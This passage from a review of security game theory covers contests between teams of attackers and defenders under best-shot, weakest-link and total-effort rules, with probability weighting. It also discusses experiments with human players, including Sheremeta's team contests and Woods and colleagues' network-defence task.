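| α = 0.6, no noise | 3 and 7 | £4.98 |
| Unweighted, λ = 1 | 4 and 6 (79%), 5 and 5 (17%), 3 and 7 (3%) | £2.21 on average |

The noisy defender errs in both directions, and her average loss is about 1.2 times the minimum. Azim and Abdallah call this ratio the Price of Quantal Anarchy and prove an upper bound on it, but the bound is very loose, at about 1.2 million in this example.

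Raising the value of the sites would help to tell the two models apart. If both sites were worth ten times as much and λ stayed the same, the noisy defender would choose the best division almost every time, because mistakes would add more to her expected loss. The weighting defender would still choose 3 and 7, because multiplying every loss by ten does not change how she weights the probabilities.

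*Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) treats quantal response and prospect theory as rival descriptions of an attacker and adds a third, anchoring. Under anchoring, people see the chances of several options as more equal than they are. With two options and a bias of 0.2, an attacker sees a 90 per cent chance as 82 per cent and a 10 per cent chance as 18 per cent. This distortion resembles Prelec's curve, but people judge a probability correctly only when it equals one divided by the number of options, which is 50 per cent with two targets and 10 per cent with ten. On Prelec's curve, the correctly judged probability is always 37 per cent, so comparing games with different numbers of targets could show which description fits better.

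## Groups of attackers

A team of attackers has the same problem as a team of defenders, because each member bears the burden of his own effort but all of them share the result. In the group contest of Chowdhury and Topolyan, the attackers follow best shot and the defenders follow weakest link. In one of their examples, a corrupt political party's secrets are only as safe as its most careless member, while the campaigners against it need just one person to find the evidence. Another is a patent race in which one firm runs several research teams in parallel while its rival relies on a chain of specialists.

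### One attacker works and every defender matches

Let *X*₁ be the highest effort among the attackers and *X*₂ the lowest effort among the defenders, both in pounds. (These are efforts, unlike the attack probability X of earlier sections.) The attack succeeds with probability

*p* = *X*₁ / (*X*₁ + *X*₂)

If the attack succeeds, each attacker gains *v*₁ and each defender loses *v*₂. All the players choose their spending at the same time, and nobody gets it back.

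An extra pound from the hardest-working attacker raises *p* by about *X*₂/(*X*₁ + *X*₂)², so he stops when *v*₁ times that amount equals £1. As in the earlier best shot and weakest link games, his teammates spend nothing and the defenders all spend the same amount, which can be any amount from which none of them wants to cut back. This holds if the last pound each spends is worth at least £1 to her, or *v*₂*X*₁/(*X*₁ + *X*₂)² ≥ 1. Together, the two conditions allow any common defence above zero and up to

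*v*₁*v*₂² / (*v*₁ + *v*₂)²

and the active attacker responds with √(*v*₁*X*₂) − *X*₂. The table shows some of these equilibria when the stakes are £100 on both sides.

| Each defender spends | Active attacker spends | Attack probability | Each defender's expected cost | Active attacker's expected gain | Idle attacker's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £25 | £25 | 50% | £75 | £25 | £50 |
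| £16 | £24 | 60% | £76 | £36 | £60 |
| £9 | £21 | 70% | £79 | £49 | £70 |
| £4 | £16 | 80% | £84 | £64 | £80 |
| £1 | £9 | 90% | £91 | £81 | £90 |

The attacker also spends less when the defence is weak, which is why the defenders lose so little when their defence falls from £25 to £16. Zero defence is not an equilibrium here, though it was when the threat was fixed. If there were no defence, the attacker would be certain to win by spending any positive amount, however small, so it would have no best amount to spend.

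To choose among the equilibria, Chowdhury and Topolyan look for one that is coalition-proof, meaning that no set of teammates could do better by changing their efforts together. If each defender spends £16 and the attacker spends £24, for example, every defender would gain about £2 if they all moved to £25 and the attacker stayed at £24. Only the equilibrium in the top row is coalition-proof. In general, the coalition-proof equilibrium has an attack probability of *v*₁/(*v*₁ + *v*₂), and the active attacker and each defender spend a share *p*(1 − *p*) of their own stakes.

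The two sides together spend a quarter of their combined stakes when the stakes are equal, and about 19 per cent when one side's stake is three times the other's. For example, an attacker and a defender whose stakes add up to £200 together spend £50 when the stakes are equal and £37.50 when they are £150 and £50. Chowdhury and Topolyan conclude that efforts grow as the stakes become more unequal, which contradicts their own formula.

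The number of people on either side does not affect the outcome. A hundred attackers do no better than one, and four defenders with equal stakes defend successfully half the time. By contrast, Clark and Konrad's single defender of four fronts held all of them only about one time in ten, because each front gave the attacker another chance to win.

### Teams whose members have different stakes

If the defenders' stakes differ, the lowest stake limits what each of them spends. When attackers' stakes are £100, defenders with stakes of £100, £100 and £25 spend at most £4 each. The attacker spends £16 and succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

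The attacker with the most at stake need not be the one who acts. Suppose two attackers have stakes of £100 and £60, and each defender has a stake of £100. In one coalition-proof equilibrium, the £100 attacker acts and succeeds half the time. In another, the £60 attacker acts. He spends about £14, each defender spends about £23, and the attack succeeds 37.5 per cent of the time. The £100 attacker then expects to gain £37.50 without spending anything, but would expect only about £27 if he took over the attack. Each defender is also better off than in the first equilibrium, with an expected cost of £61 instead of £75.

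Chowdhury and Topolyan give a condition for when a less interested attacker can carry out the attack in a coalition-proof equilibrium, but it is wrong. They compare the idle attacker's gain with what he would get in the equilibrium where he attacks, in which the defenders spend a different amount. If he stepped in, he would face the defence already in place. In the example, their condition requires the less interested attacker to have a stake of at least £50, but the correct minimum is about £42.

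When the defenders' stakes are £900, the condition errs in the opposite direction. It implies that an attacker with a stake of £10 could act while one with a stake of £100 stays idle. But the £100 attacker would expect about £1 from staying idle and £47 from acting, so he would act. For him to stay idle, the weaker attacker's stake must be at least about £63. A strong attacker can still free ride on a weaker one if their stakes are close enough, as in contests where both teams follow best shot.

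Limited budgets do not change who takes part in this contest, as one attacker still acts and the defenders still match each other's effort. When a group's efforts are added together, however, a limit on the most motivated member's budget can lead other members to contribute.

### What the choice of rule changes

Attackers' efforts can also add up. Chowdhury and Topolyan give the example of intelligence agencies that search separate territories, so their work does not overlap. Only the members with the highest stake contribute, and the model determines their total effort but not how they divide it. Against weakest-link defenders with equal stakes of £100, the attackers' total is £25 in the coalition-proof equilibrium, the same as the lone best-shot attacker's effort. If the defenders' efforts add up instead, the defenders' total is also £25.

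The table compares the three rules for a team of five defenders, when everyone's stake is £100.

| Defenders' rule | Team effort in the best equilibrium | Who pays | Team's total cost | Equilibria with less effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort (sum) | £25 | Any split among the five | £25 | None |
| Best shot | £25 | One member | £25 | None |
| Weakest link | £25 each | All five | £125 | Any lower common amount |

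The team effort is the same because, under each rule, some member weighs an extra £1 of her own money against only her own benefit from an extra £1 of team effort, ignoring what her teammates gain. If five defenders under total effort or best shot acted as one, they would have a joint stake of £500, spend about £69 and hold out five times in six instead of half the time. Acting as one would not help the weakest-link team, since an extra £1 of security is worth five times as much to the team as to one member but also costs five times as much. Free riding therefore leaves the total effort and best shot teams less secure, while the weakest-link team pays more for the same security and may fail to coordinate.

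These results hold only if efforts are added, not averaged. If security depends on the average of five defenders' spending, a pound from one of them raises the average by only 20p, so each behaves as if her stake were £20. They spend less than £3 each, and the attack succeeds 83 per cent of the time. This is still better than in the straight-line total effort game, where a group of five spent nothing, because in a contest the first few pounds of defence reduce the attack's chance of success the most.

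### Adding probability weights to the contest

Chowdhury and Topolyan's players take probabilities at face value. The following calculation adds Prelec's curve to their model and is not a result of theirs. The active attacker now maximises *v*₁*w*(*p*) − *X*₁, and each defender minimises *v*₂*w*(*p*) + *X*₂. At the coalition-proof equilibrium, an extra pound is worth exactly £1 to each of them:

*v*₁ *w*′(*p*) *X*₂ / (*X*₁ + *X*₂)² = 1

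*v*₂ *w*′(*p*) *X*₁ / (*X*₁ + *X*₂)² = 1

Dividing one equation by the other cancels the slope of the weighting curve, *w*′(*p*), and leaves *X*₁/*X*₂ = *v*₁/*v*₂. The attack probability is therefore still *v*₁/(*v*₁ + *v*₂), whatever the value of α. Putting this back into either equation shows that weighting multiplies both sides' spending by *w*′(*p*). The next table gives this factor for an α of 0.6. (In each row, larger changes in spending do not help either side.)

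| Defenders' stake compared with attackers' | Attack probability | Spending compared with unweighted players |
|---|---|---|
| 49 times | 2% | 1.80 |
| 19 times | 5% | 1.12 |
| 3 times | 25% | 0.62 |
| Equal | 50% | 0.62 |
| One third | 75% | 0.82 |
| One nineteenth | 95% | 1.75 |

With equal stakes of £100, probability weighting reduces spending by the attacker and each defender from £25 to £15.57, and the attack is as likely to succeed as before. Both sides' true expected payoffs rise by about £9 because less of their spending cancels out. In very one-sided contests, weighting makes them waste more. With stakes of £20 for the attackers and £980 for the defenders, each defender spends about £35 instead of £19, but the risk of a successful attack stays at 2 per cent. The equilibria with weaker defences also remain, and at equal stakes they still cover every probability of a successful attack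 from 50 per cent up to, but not including, 100 per cent.

When the threat was fixed, probability weighting often left defenders more exposed. Here the attackers' distortion offsets the defenders', but only when both sides distort. The table again uses stakes of £100 and an α of 0.6.

| Who weights probabilities | Active attacker spends | Each defender spends | Attack probability |
|---|---|---|---|
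| Nobody | £25.00 | £25.00 | 50% |
| Both sides | £15.57 | £15.57 | 50% |
| Only the attackers | £14.07 | £23.44 | 38% |
| Only the defenders | £24.02 | £16.08 | 60% |

Near even odds, the side that weights probabilities does worse because it undervalues the change its spending makes. At long odds, the effect reverses. If the defenders' stake is 49 times the attackers' and only the attackers weight probabilities, the attack probability rises from 2 to 2.9 per cent.

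The offset also depends on which probability the defenders weight. A defender who thinks of a break-in as a loss weights *p*, but one who thinks of safety as something to win weights her chance of holding out, 1 − *p*. On Prelec's curve, the weights of *p* and 1 − *p* do not add up to 1, so the two views lead to different choices. If the defenders weight 1 − *p*, the slopes in the two equations are *w*′(*p*) for the attackers and *w*′(1 − *p*) for the defenders, and they cancel only when *p* is 50 per cent.

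With stakes of £100 for the attackers and £300 for the defenders, the attack succeeds with a probability of 25 per cent if nobody weights probabilities or if both sides weight *p*. If the defenders instead weight their chance of holding out, the probability falls to 19 per cent. The defenders then spend about £43 each instead of £35, because the weighting curve is steeper at a 75 per cent chance of safety than at a 25 per cent risk of loss. The prediction that weighting leaves security unchanged therefore holds only if both sides distort equally and weight the same probability. Attackers stand to gain and defenders to lose, and Tversky and Kahneman's estimates for gains and losses were close but not equal, so the two sides' distortions are unlikely to cancel exactly.

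### Attackers who compete for one prize

Attackers may also be rivals. Several gangs may want to control the same computer, or to be the only seller of a stolen secret. Rent dissipation is the amount contestants spend fighting for a prize, as a share of its value. In *Contest Efforts in Light of Behavioural Considerations*, Baharad and Nitzan (2008) show that distorted probabilities can lower this share in contests with few participants, but can also push total spending above the value of the prize.

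Prelec's curve can illustrate both effects. Suppose *n* identical rivals each win with a probability equal to their share of the total spending. If they do not weight probabilities, together they spend (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize. Probability weighting multiplies this total by the slope of the curve at 1/*n*, each rival's chance of winning.

| Rivals for a £100 prize | Total spending, unweighted | Total spending, α = 0.6 |
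|---|---|---|
| 2 | £50 | £31 |
| 5 | £80 | £52 |
| 10 | £90 | £74 |
| 20 | £95 | £107 |
| 50 | £98 | £177 |

With this α, weighting reduces total spending in groups of up to 15 and raises it in larger ones. Groups of 18 or more spend more than the prize is worth. Baharad and Nitzan also identify cases with no symmetric equilibrium in fixed amounts. Keskin (2018), in *Cumulative prospect theory preferences in rent-seeking contests*, studies when equilibria exist and how much of the prize is lost if contestants follow all of cumulative prospect theory.

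Overconfidence can produce much the same observable behavior. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, model contestants who overestimate the effect of their own effort but judge their rivals' correctly. Overconfidence lowers effort with two players, because each thinks he is already likely to win, but can raise it with many.

Overconfidence and probability weighting lead to different total spending in groups of intermediate size. Ten rivals who each think their effort counts double would spend £149 in total on a £100 prize, whereas ten rivals with an α of 0.6 would spend £74. If ten gangs overspent, that would therefore be some reason to suspect overconfidence instead of probability weighting.

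### Separate attackers and the limits of force

Attackers who succeed or fail independently of each other are more dangerous than a best-shot team. If two such attackers each have a 50 per cent chance of breaking in, at least one succeeds 75 per cent of the time.

Separate attackers may also want different things. For example, a gang may hope to sell a customer database, while activists hope to deface a website. Xu and Zhuang (2019), in *A Study on a Sequential One‐Defender‐N‐Attacker Game*, point out that researchers often treat such attackers as a single player. A defender who does the same may spend her money badly if the attackers' interests are too different to combine.

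In *Blue versus Red* (2009), Fultz and Grossklags let attackers choose how hard to attack and how many targets to hit. Force runs from 0 to 1 and scales both the attacker's gain and the defender's loss. If full protection costs £30 and an attack at full force causes a £100 loss, a lone defender protects herself only if the force is above 0.3, the ratio of the protection cost to that loss.

Fultz and Grossklags describe a possible equilibrium in which the attacker limits himself to this level. If both sides choose at the same time, however, he would always gain by using more force, unless the defence was perfect. Limiting himself makes sense if the defender can see the force and respond to it. He then does best to stay just below 0.3, where he takes almost £30 and the defender does not resist.

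How much the attacker must hold back depends on the defenders' rule. A total effort group protects itself only if the force of the attack is above *Nb/L*, which is 0.6 for two defenders and 0.9 for three. Total effort groups of four or more never protect themselves, so the attacker can use full force against them. Under weakest link or best shot, the limit is 0.3 for a group of any size, provided the defenders can coordinate.

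Probability weighting also changes how much force the attacker uses. A lone defender with an α of 0.6 buys a little protection at lower levels of force, but does not buy full protection until the force reaches about 0.36. The attacker therefore uses about a fifth more force than he would against a defender who does not weight probabilities, and takes about £27 instead of £30.

The attackers in this model also risk a fine, and the chance of getting caught rises with each target. Suppose an attacker can take £30 from each member of a weakest-link network, with a 10 per cent chance per target of getting caught and a fine of £400. Attacking six members brings in £180 against an expected fine of £187, while attacking seven brings in £210 against £209, so he attacks the network of seven but not the network of six. Each extra target adds the same gain but a smaller increase in the chance of being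 fined, so he attacks either every member or none. A fine that deters attacks on small networks may therefore fail to protect large ones.

With several attackers, Fultz and Grossklags combine their forces as if each were an independent attempt, so *m* attackers who each use force *a* have a combined force of 1 − (1 − *a*)^*m*. Two attackers have a combined force of 0.3 if each uses about 0.16, and four do if each uses about 0.085. In a network of 50, four attackers would each take about £427 and face an expected fine of £398. With a fifth, each would take £344, less than the fine, so none of them would profit. If they all withdrew, one could profitably return.

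The attackers therefore have a public-good problem of their own. Each keeps what he gains from attacking harder, but if the defenders respond by protecting themselves, all the attackers lose. Fultz and Grossklags suggest that this is why some malicious software limits the damage it does, patches the computers it has infected to keep rivals out, or removes competing software. The Netsky email virus, for example, deleted the Mydoom virus from the machines it reached. Fultz and Grossklags expect sophisticated attackers to control their software centrally or to rent access to infected machines from each other, so that fewer people decide how hard to attack.

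### Do attackers gain by cooperating?

Wu, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal defence-attack strategies between one defender and two attackers*, use cumulative prospect theory to compare attackers who maximise their joint outcome with attackers who each maximise their own. The defender moves first and can strike the attackers' bases as well as protect herself. Each attacker divides a budget between attacking her and protecting his own base. Wu and colleagues conclude that attackers do better acting jointly unless the defender has the largest budget, in which case they do better acting separately.

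Their figures support a narrower conclusion. The table gives the two attackers' combined score, on prospect theory's scale for outcomes, in three of the six cases they calculate.

| Defender's budget | Destroying the target matters most: together | Apart | Own survival matters most: together | Apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of the three | −21.1 | −8.9 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| In the middle | 2.6 | 9.6 | 20.5 | 16.0 |
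| Smallest | 23.3 | 21.2 | 17.6 | 22.4 |

Attackers who care most about destroying the target do better by cooperating only when the defender is the poorest player. If they care most about their own survival, the pattern reverses. Cooperation can hurt attackers because the defender anticipates it and chooses a different defence before they move, even though the partners could still do what they would have done separately.

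Cooperating attackers also free ride. When survival matters most, the richer one often spends his whole budget on protecting himself and leaves the attack to his partner. The weighting curves are fixed in this study, as in the same group's work on a single attacker, so we can't tell from it how distorted probabilities affect cooperation.

The order of moves also matters in *Alliances and strategic advantage in contests* (2025). Allies who attack first are better off deciding separately how much to spend on arms, while allies who defend and move second are better off deciding together.

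### Breaking up a partnership

Criminals often gain from cooperating. *Toward Addressing Collusion among Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Gholami, Wilder and colleagues, 2016) mentions poachers who share the cost of storing and moving their goods, and payday lenders who work with Native American tribes because the tribes are exempt from state regulation. A defender may be able to set attackers against each other.

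The companion paper *A Game Theoretic Approach on Addressing Collusion among Human Adversaries* models two attackers with separate sets of targets. The attackers can work alone, or share everything equally and receive a bonus for each successful attack. The defender first chooses how likely each target is to have a guard.

Because the attackers share their earnings equally, the defender can break up their partnership by guarding one attacker's targets more heavily than the other's. If each attack succeeds 60 per cent of the time and the bonus is 1, colluding adds 0.6 to each attacker's expected share. An attacker who would earn 1.2 more than his partner by working alone would give up 0.6 by sharing, which cancels the benefit of colluding. Gholami and colleagues prove that the defender never needs a gap of more than twice the bonus between the two attackers' separate earnings.

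They tested this with people recruited online, who played poachers choosing where to set a snare in a wildlife park. Each player could use nine of the park's 18 areas, and a map showed the chance of getting caught in each. With a bonus of 1, the theory predicted that a gap of 0.8 or 0.9, depending on how the animals were distributed, would end all collusion. Instead, players with the better half of the park became only gradually less willing to collude as the gap widened. Players with the worse half mostly wanted to collude at every gap. The defender's best plan was more unequal against these players than against perfectly rational ones.

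Gholami and colleagues also estimated how the players weighted the chance of getting caught, and the results contradict Prelec's curve. They fitted separate curves to eight groups of players, and in every group a 10 per cent chance counted as between about 0.5 and 7 per cent. On Prelec's curve with an α of 0.6, it would count as 19 per cent. Learning from experience cannot easily explain this underweighting, because the players read the probabilities from a map.

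The estimates are rough because the same procedure also estimated how much the players cared about the animals and the penalty. But if real poachers weigh probabilities as the players did, a light patrol deters them even less than its true chance of catching them would suggest.

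## Experiments with human players

Experimenters have tested many of these predictions on people, mostly students playing for small amounts of real money. The evidence on the three rules is older and clearer than the evidence on probability weighting.

### Free riding under each rule

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, ran games with all three rules. They expected the least free riding under weakest link, where nobody can rely on another player's greater effort, and the most under best shot, where one contributor is enough. The results strongly confirmed this when players moved in turn, but when players chose simultaneously, they got only partway to the predicted outcomes.

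The order of moves matters because later players can see what earlier players did. Under best shot, they know whether someone has already paid. Sheremeta (2011) notes in *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups* that players in Harrison and Hirshleifer's best-shot game spent four times as much as the theory predicted. We would expect this from simultaneous play, where several people may pay because none of them can see what the others are doing.

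Under weakest link, guessing what others will do tends to push effort down. In Van Huyck and colleagues' large groups, most players ended up at the lowest effort when effort was costly. Later experimenters tried to prevent this by letting players talk beforehand, keeping the same people together for many rounds, or starting with a small group and adding members gradually. Sheremeta's experiment suggests that making the group compete against a rival could also help.

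### Contests between teams

Sheremeta recruited 108 Purdue University undergraduates, 36 for each rule. In each round, two teams of three competed for a prize worth 60 points to each team's strong player and 30 points to each of the other two members. Each player could spend up to 60 points, worth $1.20, and a team's chance of winning was its share of the two teams' combined effort. Players changed teams and roles after every round for 30 rounds, then played another 30 with different stakes. Five rounds from each set counted for payment, and players earned $21 on average.

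The theory is the same as in Chowdhury and Topolyan's contest. The table compares the average choices with the theory's predictions at the equilibrium that is best for each team.

| Rule | Strong player: predicted, actual | Each weak player: predicted, actual | Effort that counts: predicted, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 15, 18.9 | 0, 10.8 | 15, 40.5 |
| Best shot | 15, 15.2 | 0, 4.7 | 15, 19.9 |
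| Weakest link | 7.5, 7.7 | 7.5, 7.0 | 7.5, 4.8 |

Under total effort, the weak players should have left all the spending to the strong one, but they spent something in about 70 per cent of their choices. A weak player gained about 4 points a round on average, and would have gained nearly 13 by spending nothing if everyone else's choices had stayed the same.

Sheremeta rules out two common explanations. Most of the players disliked risk, which should have made them spend less. A dislike of inequality would have led them to the predicted equilibrium, where everyone expects to gain the same amount. He thinks players most likely identified with their team. But a team that acted as one person would have spent 30 points, so identifying with the team can't explain all of the 40.5 points spent.

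Probability weighting does not explain the overspending either. In an even contest, an α of 0.6 cuts spending to 62 per cent of the unweighted level, so the strong player should have spent about 9 points and the others still nothing. Experience narrowed the gap a little, since the strong players spent close to the predicted amount in the last 15 rounds.

The best-shot teams came much closer to the theory. The strong player made the highest effort about 75 per cent of the time, and the weak players chose an effort above zero only 28 per cent of the time. Sheremeta attributes the contrast with Harrison and Hirshleifer's game to the unequal stakes, which made one player the obvious candidate to make the effort. A group of real defenders that needs only one member to act may therefore do better if one member clearly has the most to lose.

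In the weakest-link game, players' average choice was close to the best equilibrium, but teammates often chose differently. Nearly half of all choices were above the lowest in the team, and about a third of the points players spent added no security. The gaps within teams narrowed over the rounds.

In the other set of rounds, one team's stakes were 90, 15 and 15, while the other's stayed at 60, 30 and 30. The theory predicts that the team with the 90-point player will win 60 per cent of the time under total effort and best shot, but 33 per cent under weakest link. It actually won 41 per cent of the time under total effort, 56 per cent under best shot and 42 per cent under weakest link. The total effort prediction failed because the other team's weak players contributed more than the weak players on the 90-point player's team.

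### One attacker and several targets

Kovenock and colleagues had people play the game in which an attacker needs only one breach. When the higher spender always won a target, attackers should in theory have struck one target at random, and they did so more than 80 per cent of the time. When each side's chance of winning a target was its share of the spending there, attackers should in theory have spread their spending equally over all the targets, but almost 45 per cent of the time they struck only one.

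Probability weighting can't easily explain this preference for a single strike. If an attacker weights his overall chance of a breach, the best way for him to split a given sum stays the same. If he weights each target separately, he exaggerates his small chances and should be even more willing to spread his spending.

Kovenock and colleagues found that as success became more valuable to the attackers, the attackers spent more, won more often and earned more, while the defenders spent less, won less often and earned less. These effects matched the predictions under both rules.

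### Does weighting appear in network defence?

In the experiment by Abdallah and colleagues, the 145 students protecting a network seemed to prefer spreading their money across it, which could hide or imitate probability weighting. Woods, Abdallah and colleagues (2021) tried to separate this preference from probability weighting in *Network defense and behavioral biases*. They recruited 91 Purdue students and report results for 87, because a software error lost the decision times of the other four. Each student divided 24 units of protection among the steps of a network, ten times for each of five networks. A computerised attacker saw the division and took the weakest route. One round from each task counted for payment, with $4.29 for a successful defence, and students earned about $20 on average.

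Before this, Woods and colleagues estimated each student's α by having the student act as the attacker and choose between routes. In one example, the first route had two steps, with success chances of 42 and 41 per cent, and the second had one step with a 6 per cent chance and one certain to succeed. The first route has a 17 per cent chance of working overall and the second 6 per cent, but someone who weights each step separately prefers the second if her α is below about 0.6. A program chose each new question to narrow down the estimate. The students had no calculators or pens, so that they could not easily work out the overall odds.

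A fifth of the students had an α of 0.95 or more, which is almost no distortion. Three-fifths were below 0.90, and a fifth were below 0.64, so a player with an α of 0.6 would be among the fifth who distorted probabilities most.

The same students also chose between ordinary lotteries, but the α estimated from those choices was only weakly correlated (0.17) with the α from the network task. This is further reason to doubt that α is a fixed trait. Students with a high α in the network task also made more consistent choices, so the task may partly have measured how well they could reason about the odds.

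The Red, Orange and Yellow networks resembled the building in the earlier example without its gate. The attacker went through one of two corridors with two doors each, then a final door that both routes shared. The three networks differed in how much protection each unit provided. The Blue network had a link between its two routes that no defender should protect, whatever her α. In Green, one route had five steps and the other had two. A weighting defender should put fewer units on the long route, because she overrates the small amounts of protection on its steps.

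| Network | What counts | Prediction, α = 1 | Prediction, α = 0.5 | What students did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Units on the shared door | 24 | 17.4 | 26% put all 24 there |
| Orange | Units on the shared door | 24 | 14.9 | 16% put all 24 there |
| Yellow | Units on the shared door | 15.6 | 12.7 | 14% put all 24 there |
| Blue | Units on the useless link | 0 | 0 | 46% put more than 1 there on average |
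| Green | Units on the long route | 12 | 4.8 | Over half put more than 12 there |

In the first three networks, about 40 per cent of students put less on the shared door than even a very low α could justify. Woods and colleagues also found that many students spread their units evenly over every step, including steps that did not need protecting. They found too that some students preferred to stop the attacker early and others late, although they learned the result all at once. When the students were grouped by their choices, only about 17 per cent behaved much as someone with an α of 1 would.

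To separate these habits from probability weighting, Woods and colleagues measured each student's preference for spreading by the units wasted in Blue, and the preference for early or late protection by comparing the first and last steps in Blue and Green. Each unit wasted in Blue was associated with about 3.4 fewer units on the shared door in Red, 2.8 fewer in Orange and 1.7 fewer in Yellow.

The evidence for weighting is much less consistent. After these adjustments, students with a lower α still put less on the shared door in all three networks, but the effect was not statistically significant in Red and only weakly significant in Orange. In Orange, the estimate implies that a student with an α of 0.5 would put about 9.5 fewer units there than one with an α of 1, close to the predicted 9.1. In Yellow, it implies about 14 fewer, compared with a predicted 3. These figures ignore the limits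 of 0 and 24 units. In Green, students with a lower α put more on the long route, the opposite of the theory's prediction.

Woods and colleagues conclude that weighting has some predictive power, which is fair for Orange. But a measure that predicts far too large an effect in one network and the wrong direction in another probably captures something besides weighting. Players' preference for spreading their budget is better established. A single division of the budget can't distinguish this preference from weighting either. Someone who puts 16 units on the shared door and two on each of the others could have an α of about 0.66, or could take probabilities at face value and like to cover everything.

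Practice reduced the errors but didn't remove them. Between the first and tenth rounds, estimated spending on the shared door rose by about 1.7 units in Red and 4.4 in Orange, and spending on the useless link in Blue fell by about 2.2. Yellow and Green showed no clear trend. The experiment measured α only once, before the network rounds, so we can't tell whether the students had come to weight probabilities less or just learned where to put their units.

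Engineering students came closer to the best plan in three of the five networks. Woods and colleagues cite a survey of 13 experiments, only one of which found professionals closer to standard theory than students. They also cite a study that found security professionals better than students at calculating expected values, but still averse to vague odds and sensitive to how a problem was worded.

### People in the attacker's role

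People who played poachers for Gholami and colleagues underweighted a small chance of getting caught, while students in the network task appeared to overweight small chances of success. Debarun Kar and colleagues had reported a similar pattern to the poachers' in 2015, from games in which the same people attacked repeatedly over several weeks. Their fitted curve underweights small probabilities and overweights large ones, the opposite of Prelec's curve.

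The two findings may be compatible. Both poaching studies came from the same research group and concerned the chance of a bad outcome, capture, whereas the network task concerned the chance of success. The model used for the network task also limits α to at most 1, so a student whose curve bent like the poachers' would probably have been given an α close to 1. Some of the fifth of students who appeared not to distort probabilities may have had such curves.

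Few of these players had any experience as attackers. *Discovering Cognitive Biases in Cyber Attackers’ Network Exploitation Activities* studies professional red teamers, whom organisations hire to test their networks by breaking into them. The red teamers had to obtain sensitive documents from a realistic network, and the researchers measured their biases from their actions rather than their statements. Researchers could measure probability weighting in the same way if the attackers had to choose between routes with known odds.

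Attackers can also adapt to the defenders. *Coping with Digital Extortion* reports a ransomware experiment in which defenders decide whether to invest in security and whether to pay a ransom. Appeals to invest or to refuse payment had limited effect because the attacker lowered the ransom in response, which made protection less worthwhile and payment more tempting. The study also tested a penalty for paying and let defenders communicate by text, and the results were consistent with this explanation. Fultz and Grossklags's attacker similarly holds back so that the defenders do not protect themselves.

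### Entry into winner-take-all contests

A gang deciding whether to join several rivals in pursuit of one stolen secret has a small chance of a large prize. Laferrière, Staubli and Thöni (2022) studied a similar choice outside security in *Explaining excess entry in winner-take-all markets*. They put 154 students at the University of St. Gallen into groups of 14. In each round, a player could take a sure 45 points or enter a market that paid less per person as more people entered. In one version, the entrants shared the payment equally. In the other, one entrant chosen at random took all of it. With five entrants, each received 38 points in the first version, and one received 190 in the second.

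The average payment to entrants is the same in both versions, so players who care only about expected payoffs should enter equally often. Players who dislike risk should enter less often when one winner takes all. Each group played 20 rounds of both versions, and players earned about $37 on average.

| | Average entrants, shared payment | Average entrants, winner takes all |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction without weighting | 3.5 | 3.5 |
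| First experiment | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| Prediction with estimated weighting | 3.9 | 7.3 |
| Second experiment, version played first | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Second experiment, version played second | 4.2 | 4.9 |

Laferrière and colleagues tested other explanations before turning to probability weighting. They checked whether players expected too few rivals and found that guesses about the number of entrants were accurate on average. To test whether players believed they could influence the draw, they asked how much players would pay to keep a lottery symbol they had picked. The answers did not predict entry. To test whether players enjoyed beating other people, they had 53 new players choose between the sure payment and a gamble based on earlier groups' entry decisions, with no live rivals. These players took the gamble about as often as the original players had entered.

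For the second experiment, Laferrière and colleagues recruited 134 students in Lausanne, who played both versions and then valued 40 lotteries. The weighting curve fitted to their lottery choices gives a 5 per cent chance a weight of about 17 per cent, while the median student in the Purdue network task would give it only 7 to 9 per cent. In the predicted equilibrium, the chance of beating at least ten rivals is about 0.6 per cent, and the Lausanne curve gives it a weight roughly ten times that.

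This is the strongest evidence that weighting affects behaviour in a game, because the estimates come from choices outside the game and correctly predict more entry when one winner takes all. However, entry was much lower among groups that had already played the other version. The estimates for individual players also did not significantly predict how often they entered, although players classified as weighting probabilities tended to enter more often than the rest. The 17 players classified as not weighting also entered more often than the theory predicts, so weighting is not the only cause of the extra entry.

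The entry game also differs from Sheremeta's team contests in the odds of winning. His equal teams each won half the time. Probability weighting should reduce effort at those odds, but the teams still overspent. Entrants in the winner-take-all game usually lost, and weighting makes small chances of winning look better than they are.

### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments both measured players' probability weighting and had them play total effort, weakest link and best shot games. Woods and colleagues described theirs as the first experimental study of weighting in network and attack-and-defence games, and noted in 2021 that researchers had given little attention to weighting in the more standard versions.

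A direct test could start with a lone defender, for whom the three rules are identical and other people's behaviour doesn't matter. The next stages could add computerised teammates whose investments the player knows, then real ones. If a player invested differently with real teammates, the cause would be loyalty, suspicion or guesswork, since her probability weighting would be the same. Players should start with money they can lose, because the theory concerns losses and most of these experiments paid people for success. Including a useless option, like the extra link in Blue, would help identify players who like to spread money around.

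The experimenters would need to choose the cost of protection carefully. At a cost ratio of 0.3, weighting makes no difference to a lone defender or to the equilibria under weakest link. At 0.9, a lone defender should stop short of full protection only if her α is below about 0.75. By the network measure, between a fifth and two-fifths of the Purdue students were in that range. One such player is enough to limit a weakest-link group's protection, and between 67 and 92 per cent of randomly chosen groups of five would contain at least one. A best-shot group would still be safe if a member with a higher α paid for full protection. By the Lausanne lottery estimates, a typical player would stop short of full protection, so the study should measure weighting with both the network task and lotteries and see which predicts better.

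Large groups would be a poor test of probability weighting in the total effort game. With five players, a cost ratio of 0.3 and an α of 0.8, the predicted average investment is under 4 per cent of the maximum, and the kind of extra giving that Sheremeta observed would obscure it. Groups of three offer a bigger contrast, because players who don't weight probabilities should protect themselves completely, while players with an α of 0.8 can settle at an attack probability of 69 per cent.

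The stakes would also have to be higher. At a cost ratio of 0.9, a lone defender with an α of 0.6 perceives a gain from stopping early of only about 5 per cent of the loss. If the loss were $4.29, the amount a successful defence paid at Purdue, that gain would be 23 cents. The correlations between α and spending in that experiment were mostly around 0.25. Detecting a correlation of that size four times out of five takes about 120 people who decide alone. Group games would need more, because the choices of people who play together are not independent.
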